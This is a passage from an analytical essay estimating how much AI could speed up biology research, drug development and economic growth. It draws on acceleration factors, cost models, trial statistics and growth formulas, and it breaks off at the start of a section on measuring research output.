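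Speeding up cognitive work saves more time here because it takes up more of the project. Doubling its speed saves 12 months, while doubling the speed of physical work saves 4.5. If robots did the physical work 25 times faster than people, but the scientists still read, planned and wrote at their old pace, the project would take more than two years.

The three fixed months are 8% of the original project but 83% of the fastest one. Even if all the other work took no time, the project would last three months, so it can never become more than 12 times faster (36 ÷ 3). That ceiling falls quickly in slower kinds of biology. Suppose the project still takes 36 months, but more of the physical work consists of waiting for animals or cells:

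| Non-compressible time | Both kinds of work 2x faster | Cognitive 100x, physical 25x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.5 months (1.8x) | 3.6 months (10x) | 12x |
| 6 months | 21 months (1.7x) | 6.5 months (5.6x) | 6x |
| 12 months | 24 months (1.5x) | 12.2 months (2.9x) | 3x |

If 12 months are fixed, all the physical work is waiting, and even the most advanced AI and robots imaginable would only cut the project to a third of its length. With today's 2x speedup, quadrupling the fixed time to 12 months adds only four and a half months to the project. Someone deciding whether to buy a current AI system can therefore mostly ignore fixed time, but someone who expects AI to compress decades of biology into a few years has to account for it.

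### Waiting for committees

The formula's accuracy depends on how the work is sorted. Hebenstreit and colleagues classify ethics approval and peer review as cognitive work, but most of that time is spent waiting, roughly three months for an approval and four for peer review according to the figures they cite.

If those seven months don't shrink, 17 months of cognitive work are left to speed up and 10 months are fixed. Waiting for committees would then delay the project more than waiting for cells. The 2x case takes 23 months instead of 19.5. The extreme case takes about 10.5 months instead of 3.6, so its gain falls from 10x to 3.4x.

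Committees can change how they work, unlike cells. Hebenstreit and colleagues suggest that AI could check plans and drafts continuously, with people setting standards and handling the difficult cases. A laboratory can also post a preprint so that other scientists can use the results during peer review. It therefore seems fair to treat the months spent waiting for committees and reviewers as compressible in a model of what is possible, but not in a prediction that assumes universities and journals carry on as they are.

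### Shorter projects and more projects

The formula gives project duration, which people easily mistake for throughput. In the fastest version of the example, 33 months of work shrink to about 18 days (0.6 months), and the other three months are waiting. A scientist who can start other projects during the wait could complete up to 55 times as many projects (33 ÷ 0.6), even though each one is only ten times faster.

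That only works if projects don't use scarce resources while they wait. If every project occupies the same animal room for three months, and the room was already full before AI arrived, throughput doesn't rise. The formula leaves out such bottlenecks.

It also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a student already writes the introduction while the mice age, writing it faster doesn't finish the project sooner.

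### Where 2x, 25x and 100x come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications. Most fell into two clusters, one below 3x and the other above 10x for physical tasks and 50x for cognitive ones. The researchers used 2x from the lower cluster to represent current AI spreading through ordinary laboratories, and 25x and 100x from the upper cluster to represent a future in which AI works with little supervision.

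The lower cluster seems reasonable, although some of the evidence comes from outside science. The evidence from other fields includes speedups of 1.3x in consulting, 1.7x in professional writing and 2.2x in programming. The programming figure comes from a company's report on its own product. Closer to biology, an AI system cut the time needed to analyze one kind of cell measurement from 10–20 minutes to 5. A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

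The upper cluster is much less reliable. A system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors said such articles took them. An agent called BioResearcher finished computational research cycles in about 8 hours, compared with a traditional 7 to 14 weeks. Like Biomni's 20 minutes, both figures compare a machine's running time with a person's and don't show how long a scientist would need to check the result.

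Some of the largest physical factors are projections. One protein engineering project took 6 months, compared with the usual 6 to 12. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. The projection for continuous operation gives a factor of 15 to 50, but the measured factor was between 1 and 2.

A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for customers by remote control, claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. It estimates that its customers publish only about twice as fast, after one year instead of 1.96 years. Both figures come from the company's internal data, so neither deserves much trust, but a gap like this is expected when only one stage of research speeds up.

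Hebenstreit and colleagues call 25x and 100x conservative because some publications reported larger speedups. The figures are conservative for the tasks AI does best, but applying 100x to every hour of reading, planning, analysis and writing is generous, because nobody has shown it for most of those hours. If scientists spent a tenth of the original 24 months verifying the AI's output, that alone would lengthen the fastest project to six months and cut the gain from 10x to 6x.

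### What eight biologists rejected

The researchers then asked their eight senior biologists whether the extreme factors could have applied to projects they had led. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the factor was too high. Seven of eight thought the same about the factor for carrying out experiments, and seven of eight about the factor for generating hypotheses.

The experts were more willing to accept a 100x speedup for paperwork. Four of seven found it plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for preparing manuscripts and three of eight for publication. The remaining answers were split between too high and too low. However, one expert wrote that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' responses could not be changed. Another pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time".

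If the experts are right that AI only doubles the speed of experiments, the project takes at least 7.7 months instead of 3.6. It would take even longer if they are also right about design and hypotheses, which count as cognitive work in the model.

When asked what else might limit acceleration, all eight named the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools. Two called it a moderate limit, four a major one and two a crucial one. Most considered the need for humans to set the direction of research a minor or insignificant limit.

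Eight people are too few to settle any of this, and projects that end up in leading journals are probably longer and more elaborate than most. Expert opinion on AI in the laboratory also has a poor record, although in the Active Site trial the experts expected too much from AI rather than too little. The most useful information from the eight may be how their projects divided time. Cognitive steps took up 73%, close to the 67% in the invented project, so the invented project is fairly close to real biomedical work in that respect.

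### What a fixed budget would buy

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the study of research sessions described earlier, also contains an economic model. The model estimates how much more research a field could produce with the same budget, so its results describe throughput rather than how long a project takes.

Anthropic started with the tasks in Althoff's dataset and assigned each one a level of AI involvement, based on how well AI should be able to do it. The five levels range from none to full automation and represent AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the task's human hours. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, current AI could take over 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

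Anthropic assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour. Replacing $95 of human work therefore costs $6. In a field where AI takes over 38% of the hours, the same amount of research would cost about 64% as much, and the same budget would buy about 1.55 times as much research.

The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do:

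| Field | AI at its present level, used everywhere | Most non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02x | 7x | 15–16x |
| Computer science | 1.96x | about 8x | 15–16x |
| Chemistry | 1.41x | 2–3x | 3–4x |

The last two chemistry figures are ranges for laboratory sciences as a group. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the same 3–4x for biology, chemistry and materials science if AI does everything except the physical work. Chemistry's 1.41x is probably a fair guide for biology today, since hands-on tasks take up about 40% of research time in both fields.

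The middle column, which 新智元 describes as handing 75% of non-physical work to AI, is the hardest to interpret. If AI took over exactly 75% of the hours in every task, the same budget would buy only about 3.4 times as much research, so the 8x figure for computer science must rest on more generous assumptions.

The 16x figure is the ratio of two prices, $95 and $6 (about 15.8). Once AI can do a whole project, the only limit left in the model is what the AI costs. Halving that cost would double the figure even if the AI got no better at science.

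### Complements and the substitution parameter

In biology, the result depends on how far one kind of work can replace another. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Data analysis and experiments are complements, because a laboratory with unlimited analysts and one microscope would pay a lot for a second microscope.

The substitution parameter, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0, every finding needs a fixed amount of each kind. Above 0, cheap work can partly replace expensive work. For example, a laboratory might need fewer animals if it plans an experiment more carefully or analyses it more thoroughly. Tasks count as complements for any σ below 1.

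A version with just two kinds of work shows what the parameter does. Let *p* be the physical share of the original cost, and *c* the new cost of non-physical work as a fraction of the old. The cost of one unit of research, compared with before, is

(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*^(1 − σ))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

and the gain in output is 1 divided by that. At σ = 0 this is the same formula as for a single task that takes up a share of a project. At exactly σ = 1, the cost becomes *c*^(1 − *p*). With *p* at 40%, as in biology, and *c* at 6 ÷ 95, full automation of the non-physical work gives:

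| σ | Research output | Physical work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3x | 2.3x |
| 0.5 | 3.3x | 1.8x |
| 1 | 5.2x | unchanged |

In this simplified version, Anthropic's figure of 3–4x for biology corresponds to a σ between about 0.4 and 0.7. Cheaper AI would help biology much less than mathematics. At σ = 0.5, halving the cost of AI would raise biology's gain from 3.3x to 3.9x.

With σ at 0.5, biologists get 3.3 times the output partly by doing 1.8 times as much lab work (last column of the table), which they fund with money they no longer spend on analysis and writing. They would need nearly twice as much bench space, microscope time and animal housing, and people with the skills to use them. Radar Digital notes that the simulations don't fully account for equipment and materials. Including them fully would hardly change the results for statistics, but it could remove a good part of the gain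 in biology.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Anthropic presents these results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. A forecast would have to estimate when AI will be able to do all non-physical work and how many laboratories will use it, but the model takes both as given. Even the present-day scenario assumes that everyone in a field hands over every hour of work that current AI could handle.

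Chemistry's 41% is therefore a potential gain and can't be compared directly with what scientists report today. The hours saved in Google's survey would give a biologist who spends the whole week on research about 13% more output. Some of the gap may close as more people learn to use the tools, and some may be due to AI that was ranked as capable of a task but needs a lot of supervision to do it.

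About 40% of the scientists Anthropic surveyed expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and 64% expected it by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. These forecasts don't supply the missing date, because the scientists disagree widely and because a project that AI runs on its own may still have to wait for a laboratory.

The two models agree quite well if physical work stays as it is. In the three-year project, doubling the speed of cognitive work alone gives an overall speedup of 1.5x, and making it 100 times faster gives about 3x. Anthropic's figures for laboratory science are 1.41x and 3–4x. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both models assume that between a third and two-fifths of the work is physical and that AI doesn't speed it up, and any model with those assumptions will give similar results. Hebenstreit and colleagues reach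 10x only by adding robots.

### When the steps themselves change

The best argument against both models is that they estimate how fast AI can complete the existing steps of research, while new tools often make a step unnecessary. A model built in 2019 for a laboratory that needed to know a protein's shape would have classed growing crystals of the protein as slow physical work, some of it non-compressible. Two years later, the laboratory could look up a predicted shape and go straight to studying what the protein did.

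Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the replacement of experiments with computer simulations because they considered such changes too hard to predict or quantify. That is sensible for a paper about current methods, but it means their ceiling applies only to biology as it is done today. Anthropic's substitution parameter lets analysis replace some experiments as analysis becomes easier, but only to a degree that the modellers choose in advance.

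AI could also help scientists choose better experiments. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads. Google DeepMind reports that in 2024, before the team had published the answer, he described the problem to its Co-Scientist system. Within two days the system returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's own conclusion that the bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

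Had Penadés received that list at the start, he might have saved years, and no acceleration factor for "hypothesis generation" would have captured it.

AI could exceed the 3x ceiling by raising the success rate of projects. In the version of the three-year project with 12 fixed months, if one project in four leads to a real finding, each finding takes an average of 144 months of project time (36 ÷ 0.25). Extreme acceleration cuts that to about 49 months, a speedup close to the ceiling. If AI also doubles the success rate, each project still takes about a year but fewer fail, so the average falls to about 24 months, a speedup of nearly 6x.

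So the ceilings in these models apply only to how quickly scientists can complete a given project. People usually want to know how quickly scientists can learn things, and the ceilings don't apply to that.

### The limit set by validation

The main reply comes from Google DeepMind's own essay, which describes AI agents as "conjecture machines" that make ideas abundant and cheap while testing them remains slow and costly. An agent can propose a gene that might reverse cell ageing, but can't establish that it does. Codreanu and colleagues found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which is consistent with this.

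The Penadés story also has limits as evidence. The team could recognise the first answer as correct because it had already done the experiments. A team without those results would have had five plausible explanations and would still have had to test at least one. AI could have saved only the time spent finding the idea and any time spent on experiments testing wrong ones. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much of the decade went into finding the idea and how much into proving it. The story is also a single success, chosen by the company that built the system. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead work on Co-Scientist, concedes that one invented claim on the tenth page of its output can make the whole output worthless.

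Similarly, a prediction can replace an experiment only if researchers know how often such predictions are right. Most of biology has no archive like the experimental structures used to train AlphaFold 2. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite work showing that the published literature rarely includes failed experiments, and that cell behavior remains difficult to predict without much more data on how cells respond when scientists disturb them. Laboratories would therefore have to run a great many experiments before predictions could safely replace any.

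Anthropic's ranking of tasks supports the same conclusion. According to 新智元, AI's expected ability on a task had a correlation of 0.78 with how well the task suits reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and feedback. Tasks suit it when a computer can simulate them or check the result quickly, so AI gets the least practice on questions that take months to answer in a laboratory.

Automated laboratories would help, and governments are starting to pay for them. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. But Google DeepMind, which is also investing in such laboratories, says they are expensive and still at an early stage.

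How much this limit matters depends on how good the predictions are. Suppose that one in a hundred hypotheses is true, and that an AI system approves 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It would approve about six of every hundred hypotheses, and about one in seven of those approved would be true. A laboratory would then need to test about seven hypotheses to find a true one, instead of a hundred. This gain would be far larger than any from faster writing or analysis, even though each experiment would take as long as before.

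The same system would be nearly useless if it approved half of the false hypotheses instead of 5%. The laboratory would then have to test about 63 ideas for each true one. A biologist could not tell from the system's fluent explanations which of the two versions she had. She would have to test a good sample of the hypotheses it approved, along with some it rejected, and count how many in each group were true.

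## From faster research to economic effects

Finding true hypotheses faster makes people healthier or richer only after someone turns the findings into products, shows that they work and gets people to use them. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led Google's study of scientists, told Gamble that if AI pushes science, "it will also be pushing economic growth". That is probably right in the long run, but the size and timing of the effect depend mostly on steps outside the laboratory.

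### From a finding to a patient

Data are better for drugs than for most other products of biological research. The approval rate and trial time below come from OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), an essay arguing for the use of AI in medicine.

| Link | Quantity needed | Best available data | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Extra true findings per year | Indirect: surveys and paper counts | Months to years |
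| Candidate drugs | Share of findings that lead to a candidate | Companies' own timelines | About 18 months to six years |
| Trials and approval | Chance that a candidate reaches the market | 7.9% of drugs that enter trials | Median of 8.3 years |
| Adoption | Patients who take the new drug | Sales and prescriptions | Several years |
| Health | Healthy years gained per patient | Trial endpoints, then long follow-up | Months to decades |
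| Income | Value of a healthy year, and any extra work done | Wage studies and national accounts | Years to decades |

Multiplying the quantities gives the yearly value of the research:

*V* = *F* × *c* × *p* × *n* × *h* × *v*

*F* is the number of findings per year, *c* the number of candidate drugs per finding and *p* the chance that a candidate wins approval. An approved drug reaches *n* patients and gives each of them *h* healthy years, with each year worth *v*. If AI raises *F* by 50% and nothing else changes, *V* eventually rises by 50% too. But the other terms may well change. If the extra findings are ones laboratories would once have considered too minor to pursue, a smaller share of them will lead to drugs.

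The health gain also has to be measured against existing treatments. In one trial, zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda developed with some help from AI, completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for an older pill, Sotyktu. For patients who could have taken Sotyktu, the gain is 21 more people in a hundred with clear skin.

Adoption can be slow even for an approved drug. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), Bristol Myers Squibb hoped Sotyktu would become a blockbuster when it launched the pill in 2022, but worldwide sales in 2025 were $291 million.

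Past improvements in research tools are a reason for caution. OpenAI notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, one method of making chemical compounds became 800 times more productive and DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. Perhaps the decline would have been worse without these tools. The number of new drugs per dollar halved roughly every nine years, so if that trend continued, a one-time doubling from AI would offset only about nine years of decline.

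### A drug that takes 13 years

Suppose discovery takes 5 years and clinical development, meaning trials in people and approval, takes 8. If AI doubles the speed of discovery, the total falls from 13 years to 10.5.

| Change | Discovery | Clinical development | Total | Gain in duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years | – |
| Discovery 2x faster | 2.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 1.24x |
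| Discovery 10x faster | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.53x |
| Clinical time cut by 20% | 5 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 1.14x |
| Discovery 2x faster, clinical time cut by 20% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 1.46x |

Even if discovery were instant, 8 years would remain, a speedup of about 1.6x. The 20% cut is roughly the estimate in one analysis cited by OpenAI for AI tools that help design trials and find patients. But average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

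Administrative changes can matter as much as technology. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its average review time from 26.6 months to 9.9. That saves almost a year and a half, more than half of what doubling the speed of discovery would save in this example.

Faster discovery could also produce more drugs. If 100 candidates enter trials each year and 8% succeed, patients get 8 new drugs a year. Doubling the number of candidates would double the number of new drugs eight years later, but only if hospitals can run twice as many trials and the added candidates succeed as often as the others. If hospitals can test only 120 candidates, the number of new drugs rises from 8 to 9.6 a year. If they can test all 200, but the added 100 succeed half as often, it rises to 12.

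Trial capacity is hard to expand because it depends on volunteers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that AI could worsen the shortage of volunteers if it helps companies design treatments for narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from. They work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in being optimistic about AI and science, so their warning deserves some weight.

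### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually in a small number of people. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 tests that in a larger group. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1 by the end of 2023, a rate of 88% compared with 40–65% historically. The success rate in Phase 2 was about 40%.

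The Phase 1 result is encouraging but far from conclusive. With 24 drugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. The interval starts just above the historical range, but it includes 70%, the approximate share of all drugs that pass Phase 1 according to an FDA guide quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

AI companies may also have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI-derived programmes involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

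The Phase 2 data are even more limited, as AI companies had completed only ten trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The article gives an industry average success rate of 29%, which would make 40% look like an improvement, but the Boston Consulting Group considered 40% ordinary. If four drugs out of ten succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the data are consistent with either view.

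Santoro (2026), writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that AI has mostly reduced the cost of designing a molecule that is safe and binds to its target, which was already the cheap part of drug development. Molecule design is a chemistry and physics problem with plenty of data, but choosing a target that will change the course of a disease requires knowledge of human biology that nobody has yet.

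A simple calculation supports the argument. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase 1, $13 million in Phase 2 and at least $20 million in Phase 3. Suppose 50% of drugs pass Phase 1, 40% of those pass Phase 2, and 40% of those pass Phase 3 and win approval, so 8% of drugs are approved overall. Suppose also that AI improves one stage by 70%.

| Stage that improves | Approvals per 100 candidates | Trial cost per approval |
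|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | $181 million |
| Phase 1 (50% to 85%) | 13.6 | $161 million |
| Phase 2 (40% to 68%) | 13.6 | $127 million |
| Phase 3 and approval (40% to 68%) | 13.6 | $107 million |

All three improvements produce the same number of extra drugs. But better results in Phase 1 cut the cost of each approval by only 11%, because more drugs go on to fail in expensive later trials. If no more Phase 2 trials can be run, better Phase 1 results produce no extra drugs.

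### What rentosertib can and cannot settle

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Recursion, a prominent company in the field, dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs of a benefit did not last.

Zasocitinib is closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in mid-March 2027. But its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether AI discovered it. The drug also blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, so its approval would provide little evidence that AI can choose good targets.

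Rentosertib is a better test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal. In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose could then breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, so the effect could easily shrink in a larger trial.

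In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's notice. The primary endpoint is how fast patients lose lung capacity.

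The history of the lung-scarring drug mentioned earlier, which went from target to candidate in about 18 months, resembles the 13-year example. The project began around 2019, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The total would then be ten or eleven years, compared with the usual 12 to 15 that OpenAI gives. An early stage that was about three times faster would have made the whole process perhaps 1.1 to 1.5 times faster.

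Even a clear success would be only one drug, with no matching project done without AI. The same problem affects Moderna and Merck's cancer vaccine, which uses machine learning to help design each patient's dose. In August 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine had met its main endpoint in a Phase 3 melanoma trial. That is good evidence that the vaccine works, but the trial had no group whose vaccines were designed without machine learning.

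### Research effort and economic growth

Economists usually describe the link between research and growth with an idea production function. A common version is

growth rate of *A* = α × *S* ÷ *A*^β

*A* is the economy's stock of ideas, measured by how productive people are. *S* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* grows. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth steady forever, but if it is above zero, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

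*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that US research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had not increased. Research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, had therefore fallen 41-fold. For new drugs, it fell roughly fivefold between 1970 and 2015. The paper's estimate of β for the whole economy was 3.1.

Part of this fall comes from measuring progress in percentages. If researchers add the same amount to productivity every year, the percentage gain shrinks as the total grows, so their work appears to become less effective. But even keeping the percentage gain constant has required more and more researchers across the economy.

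Suppose AI permanently doubles effective research effort in an economy whose productivity was growing by 1.5% a year. Growth doubles to 3% at first, then drifts back towards 1.5% as ideas get harder to find. With β at 3.1, productivity is about 11% higher than otherwise after ten years, and 25% higher in the long run (2^(1 ÷ 3.1) = 1.25). This would be an enormous benefit, but it would be a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Permanently faster growth would require AI's contribution to keep increasing faster than research effort did before.

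Speeding up biology alone would have a smaller effect. In Anthropic's scenario for today's AI in chemistry, which is a reasonable guide to biology, research output rises by 41%. If biology made up a quarter of all research, the same rise in biology would increase total research effort by about 10% and productivity by about 3% in the long run.

The formula treats all research effort as interchangeable, so an extra million hours of AI analysis counts even if no laboratory can test the results. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed how tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back growth even when AI automates nearly everything else. Clinical trials could be one of those tasks. OpenAI hopes AI will help scientists connect fields that have grown too specialised for researchers in one to follow work in another. That might also lower β,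 but no study has measured this effect.

### What a faster cure is worth

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated how much society gets back from a dollar of research. Their basic formula is

return = (*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*x* ÷ *y*)

Here *g* is the growth that innovation produces, *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less, and *x* ÷ *y* is the share of national income spent on innovation. One year's research raises income by *g* permanently, and dividing by *r* gives the present value of that gain. With *g* at 1.8%, *r* at 5% and spending at 2.7% of income, each dollar returns about $13. Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below $4, even with cautious assumptions. Counting health benefits and gains to other countries could push it above $20.

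Delay reduces the return. If all the benefits arrived after 13 years, the $13.30 would be worth $7.10 today. If nothing else changed, doubling the speed of discovery would shorten the wait to 10.5 years and raise that value to $8.00, an increase of about 13%.

This formula gives the average return on past research. AI could raise that return if the same spending produced more growth, but the average doesn't measure the value of an additional AI-generated hypothesis. That value depends on whether anyone tests the hypothesis and whether someone else would have thought of it anyway.

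National income also leaves out most of the value of health. A retired person who gains five healthy years adds little to national income. Economists therefore estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death, for example from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. Murphy and Topel used this approach in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) and estimated that permanently cutting US cancer deaths by 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion.

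A hypothetical drug gives 20,000 patients a year one extra healthy year each. At $150,000 per healthy year, the benefit is $3 billion a year. If the drug would have been discovered anyway, and AI brings it to patients 2.5 years sooner, the gain is worth about $4 billion today at a 5% discount rate. If nobody would have found the drug without AI, the gain is the drug's whole value. Assuming nothing better ever replaces the drug, that is about $32 billion today, even if it takes the full 13 years to reach patients.

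An AI system that finds drugs people would have missed could be worth much more than one that only speeds up the discovery of drugs they would have found anyway.

### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum considers it highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. Amodei has since become more careful about public claims, and wrote in August 2026 that saying AI can cure cancer had become more of a cliché than an inspiration.

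Much of the gap between optimistic and sceptical forecasts comes from assumptions about clinical trials. Suppose discovery now takes five years and clinical development takes eight. An optimist expects discovery to become ten times faster and clinical development to fall to four years, so a drug would take 4.5 years in total. A sceptic expects discovery to become twice as fast and clinical development to stay at eight years, for a total of 10.5. Their estimates differ by six years, and four of those would remain if they agreed about discovery.

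Amodei's reason for expecting faster trials is that many of today's drugs barely work, so it takes a large trial to detect their effect. The statistics support him up to a point. A trial with the usual standards needs about

16 ÷ *d*²

patients per group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients (its standard deviation). An effect of 0.25 requires 256 people per group. Doubling the effect reduces that to 64, which could save a year or more of recruitment.

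A stronger drug doesn't shorten a 52-week follow-up or make rare side effects easier to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people. Takeda's data on zasocitinib come from nearly that many. Trials of much better drugs would probably be shorter, but for a chronic disease they seem unlikely to take only a few months.

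The success rate matters even more. If AI becomes good enough at choosing targets to double the share of drugs that work, the same number of trials will yield twice as many medicines. Santoro, though sceptical, calls it an open question whether AI can do this. Rentosertib will provide some of the first evidence.

Some forecasts differ mainly because they count different things. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect (4.6%) by the average cost saving (about 14%). Doubling research effort in the idea production function gave 11% over the same period.

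Acemoglu's method counts cheaper ways of doing existing work and largely leaves out new scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. He may be right about the timing for drugs, since a drug discovered today would probably reach patients after 2034. But his figures for what AI can do date from around 2023 and are now far too low. The 11% is probably too high, because it assumes that AI immediately doubles all research and that new ideas raise productivity at once.

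### Laboratories that never use AI

AI can also help biologists who don't use it. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs experiments for other companies, used GPT-5 to test more than 36,000 ways of making proteins outside living cells, and cut the production cost by 40%. If Ginkgo passes on the saving, its customers can afford more experiments. People who learned a technique with AI can take the skill to a laboratory that doesn't use AI. Automated laboratories can sell their services to small teams that can't afford the robots.

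A comparison between laboratories with and without AI would underestimate AI's total effect because of these spillovers. It would overestimate the effect if the laboratories with AI took microscope time or grants from the others.

Making biology cheaper and easier also changes the risk of deliberate harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from an industry group of AI developers, describes how the risk could rise if more people become able to use advanced biological tools or if experts become able to do more with them. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* adds that physical barriers, such as the need for equipment and trained staff, still matter but are getting weaker.

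The same progress strengthens defence. Better monitoring of wastewater and air could catch an outbreak sooner, and faster vaccine production could limit the damage. Companies that make DNA to order can use better software to screen for dangerous requests. Much of this would be useful even if nobody attempted an attack, because it also protects against natural outbreaks.

Whether the risk rises or falls overall depends on how these changes combine:

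risk = people able to cause harm × share who try × chance of success × damage

Suppose easier biology doubles the number of people who can cause harm, while better detection and vaccines reduce the damage. The overall risk falls by a fifth if they reduce the damage by 60% (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), but rises by a fifth if they reduce it by only 40% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Nobody can estimate any of these quantities closely enough to tell the two cases apart.

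No existing dataset can determine the net effect. Large biological attacks are so rare that we would expect several years without one whether the risk had doubled or halved. Uplift trials with novices give some evidence about ability and the chance of success, but little about how many people would try. Data on vaccines and outbreak detection come from natural diseases, which don't adapt to defences the way an attacker might.

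Timing also complicates the answer, because a new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone, while someone planning harm doesn't need a regulator's approval. Faster research could therefore raise the risk for several years and lower it afterwards. Governments can shorten that period by paying for monitoring and vaccine factories before they need them.

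## How output could be measured directly

Estimates of the value of AI-assisted biology start from the number of extra findings per year, which nobody has measured. The most direct way to measure it would be a randomised trial in which working biologists do research with and without AI. Such a trial is harder to design than one with novices, because the participants already know how to do the work and have their own projects.

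### Whom to randomise

Researchers could randomise access to AI by task, person or whole laboratory. METR randomised by task in its trials with programmers, who each listed tasks from their own project. A biologist could list image analyses and cloning plans in the same way.

Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI works well for measuring time per task, because each person supplies many comparisons, but it can't measure throughput. If AI saves a biologist four hours on Monday's task, she may spend them on Tuesday's task, which she has to do without AI. Both tasks then benefit from AI, but comparing them doesn't reveal the benefit to Tuesday's task.

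Randomising people lets researchers follow everything a scientist does, but members of a laboratory share their work. Paskov and colleagues list laboratories among the settings where sharing is most likely to distort a trial. If a student with AI writes a program for counting cells, the student at the next bench will probably use it too, and the trial will understate the laboratory's gain.

Competition for equipment has the opposite effect. Suppose a microscope has 20 slots a week, and the two halves of a laboratory use 10 each. If the half with AI starts using 12, leaving 8 for the other half, the trial will show a 50% gain (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5), even though the laboratory runs no more experiments than before.

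Randomising whole laboratories is the best choice for measuring throughput because it avoids most sharing between study groups and all competition between them within a laboratory, but it takes many more people. Recruiting one scientist from each of many laboratories is a reasonable compromise for work that one person does alone.

### What to count

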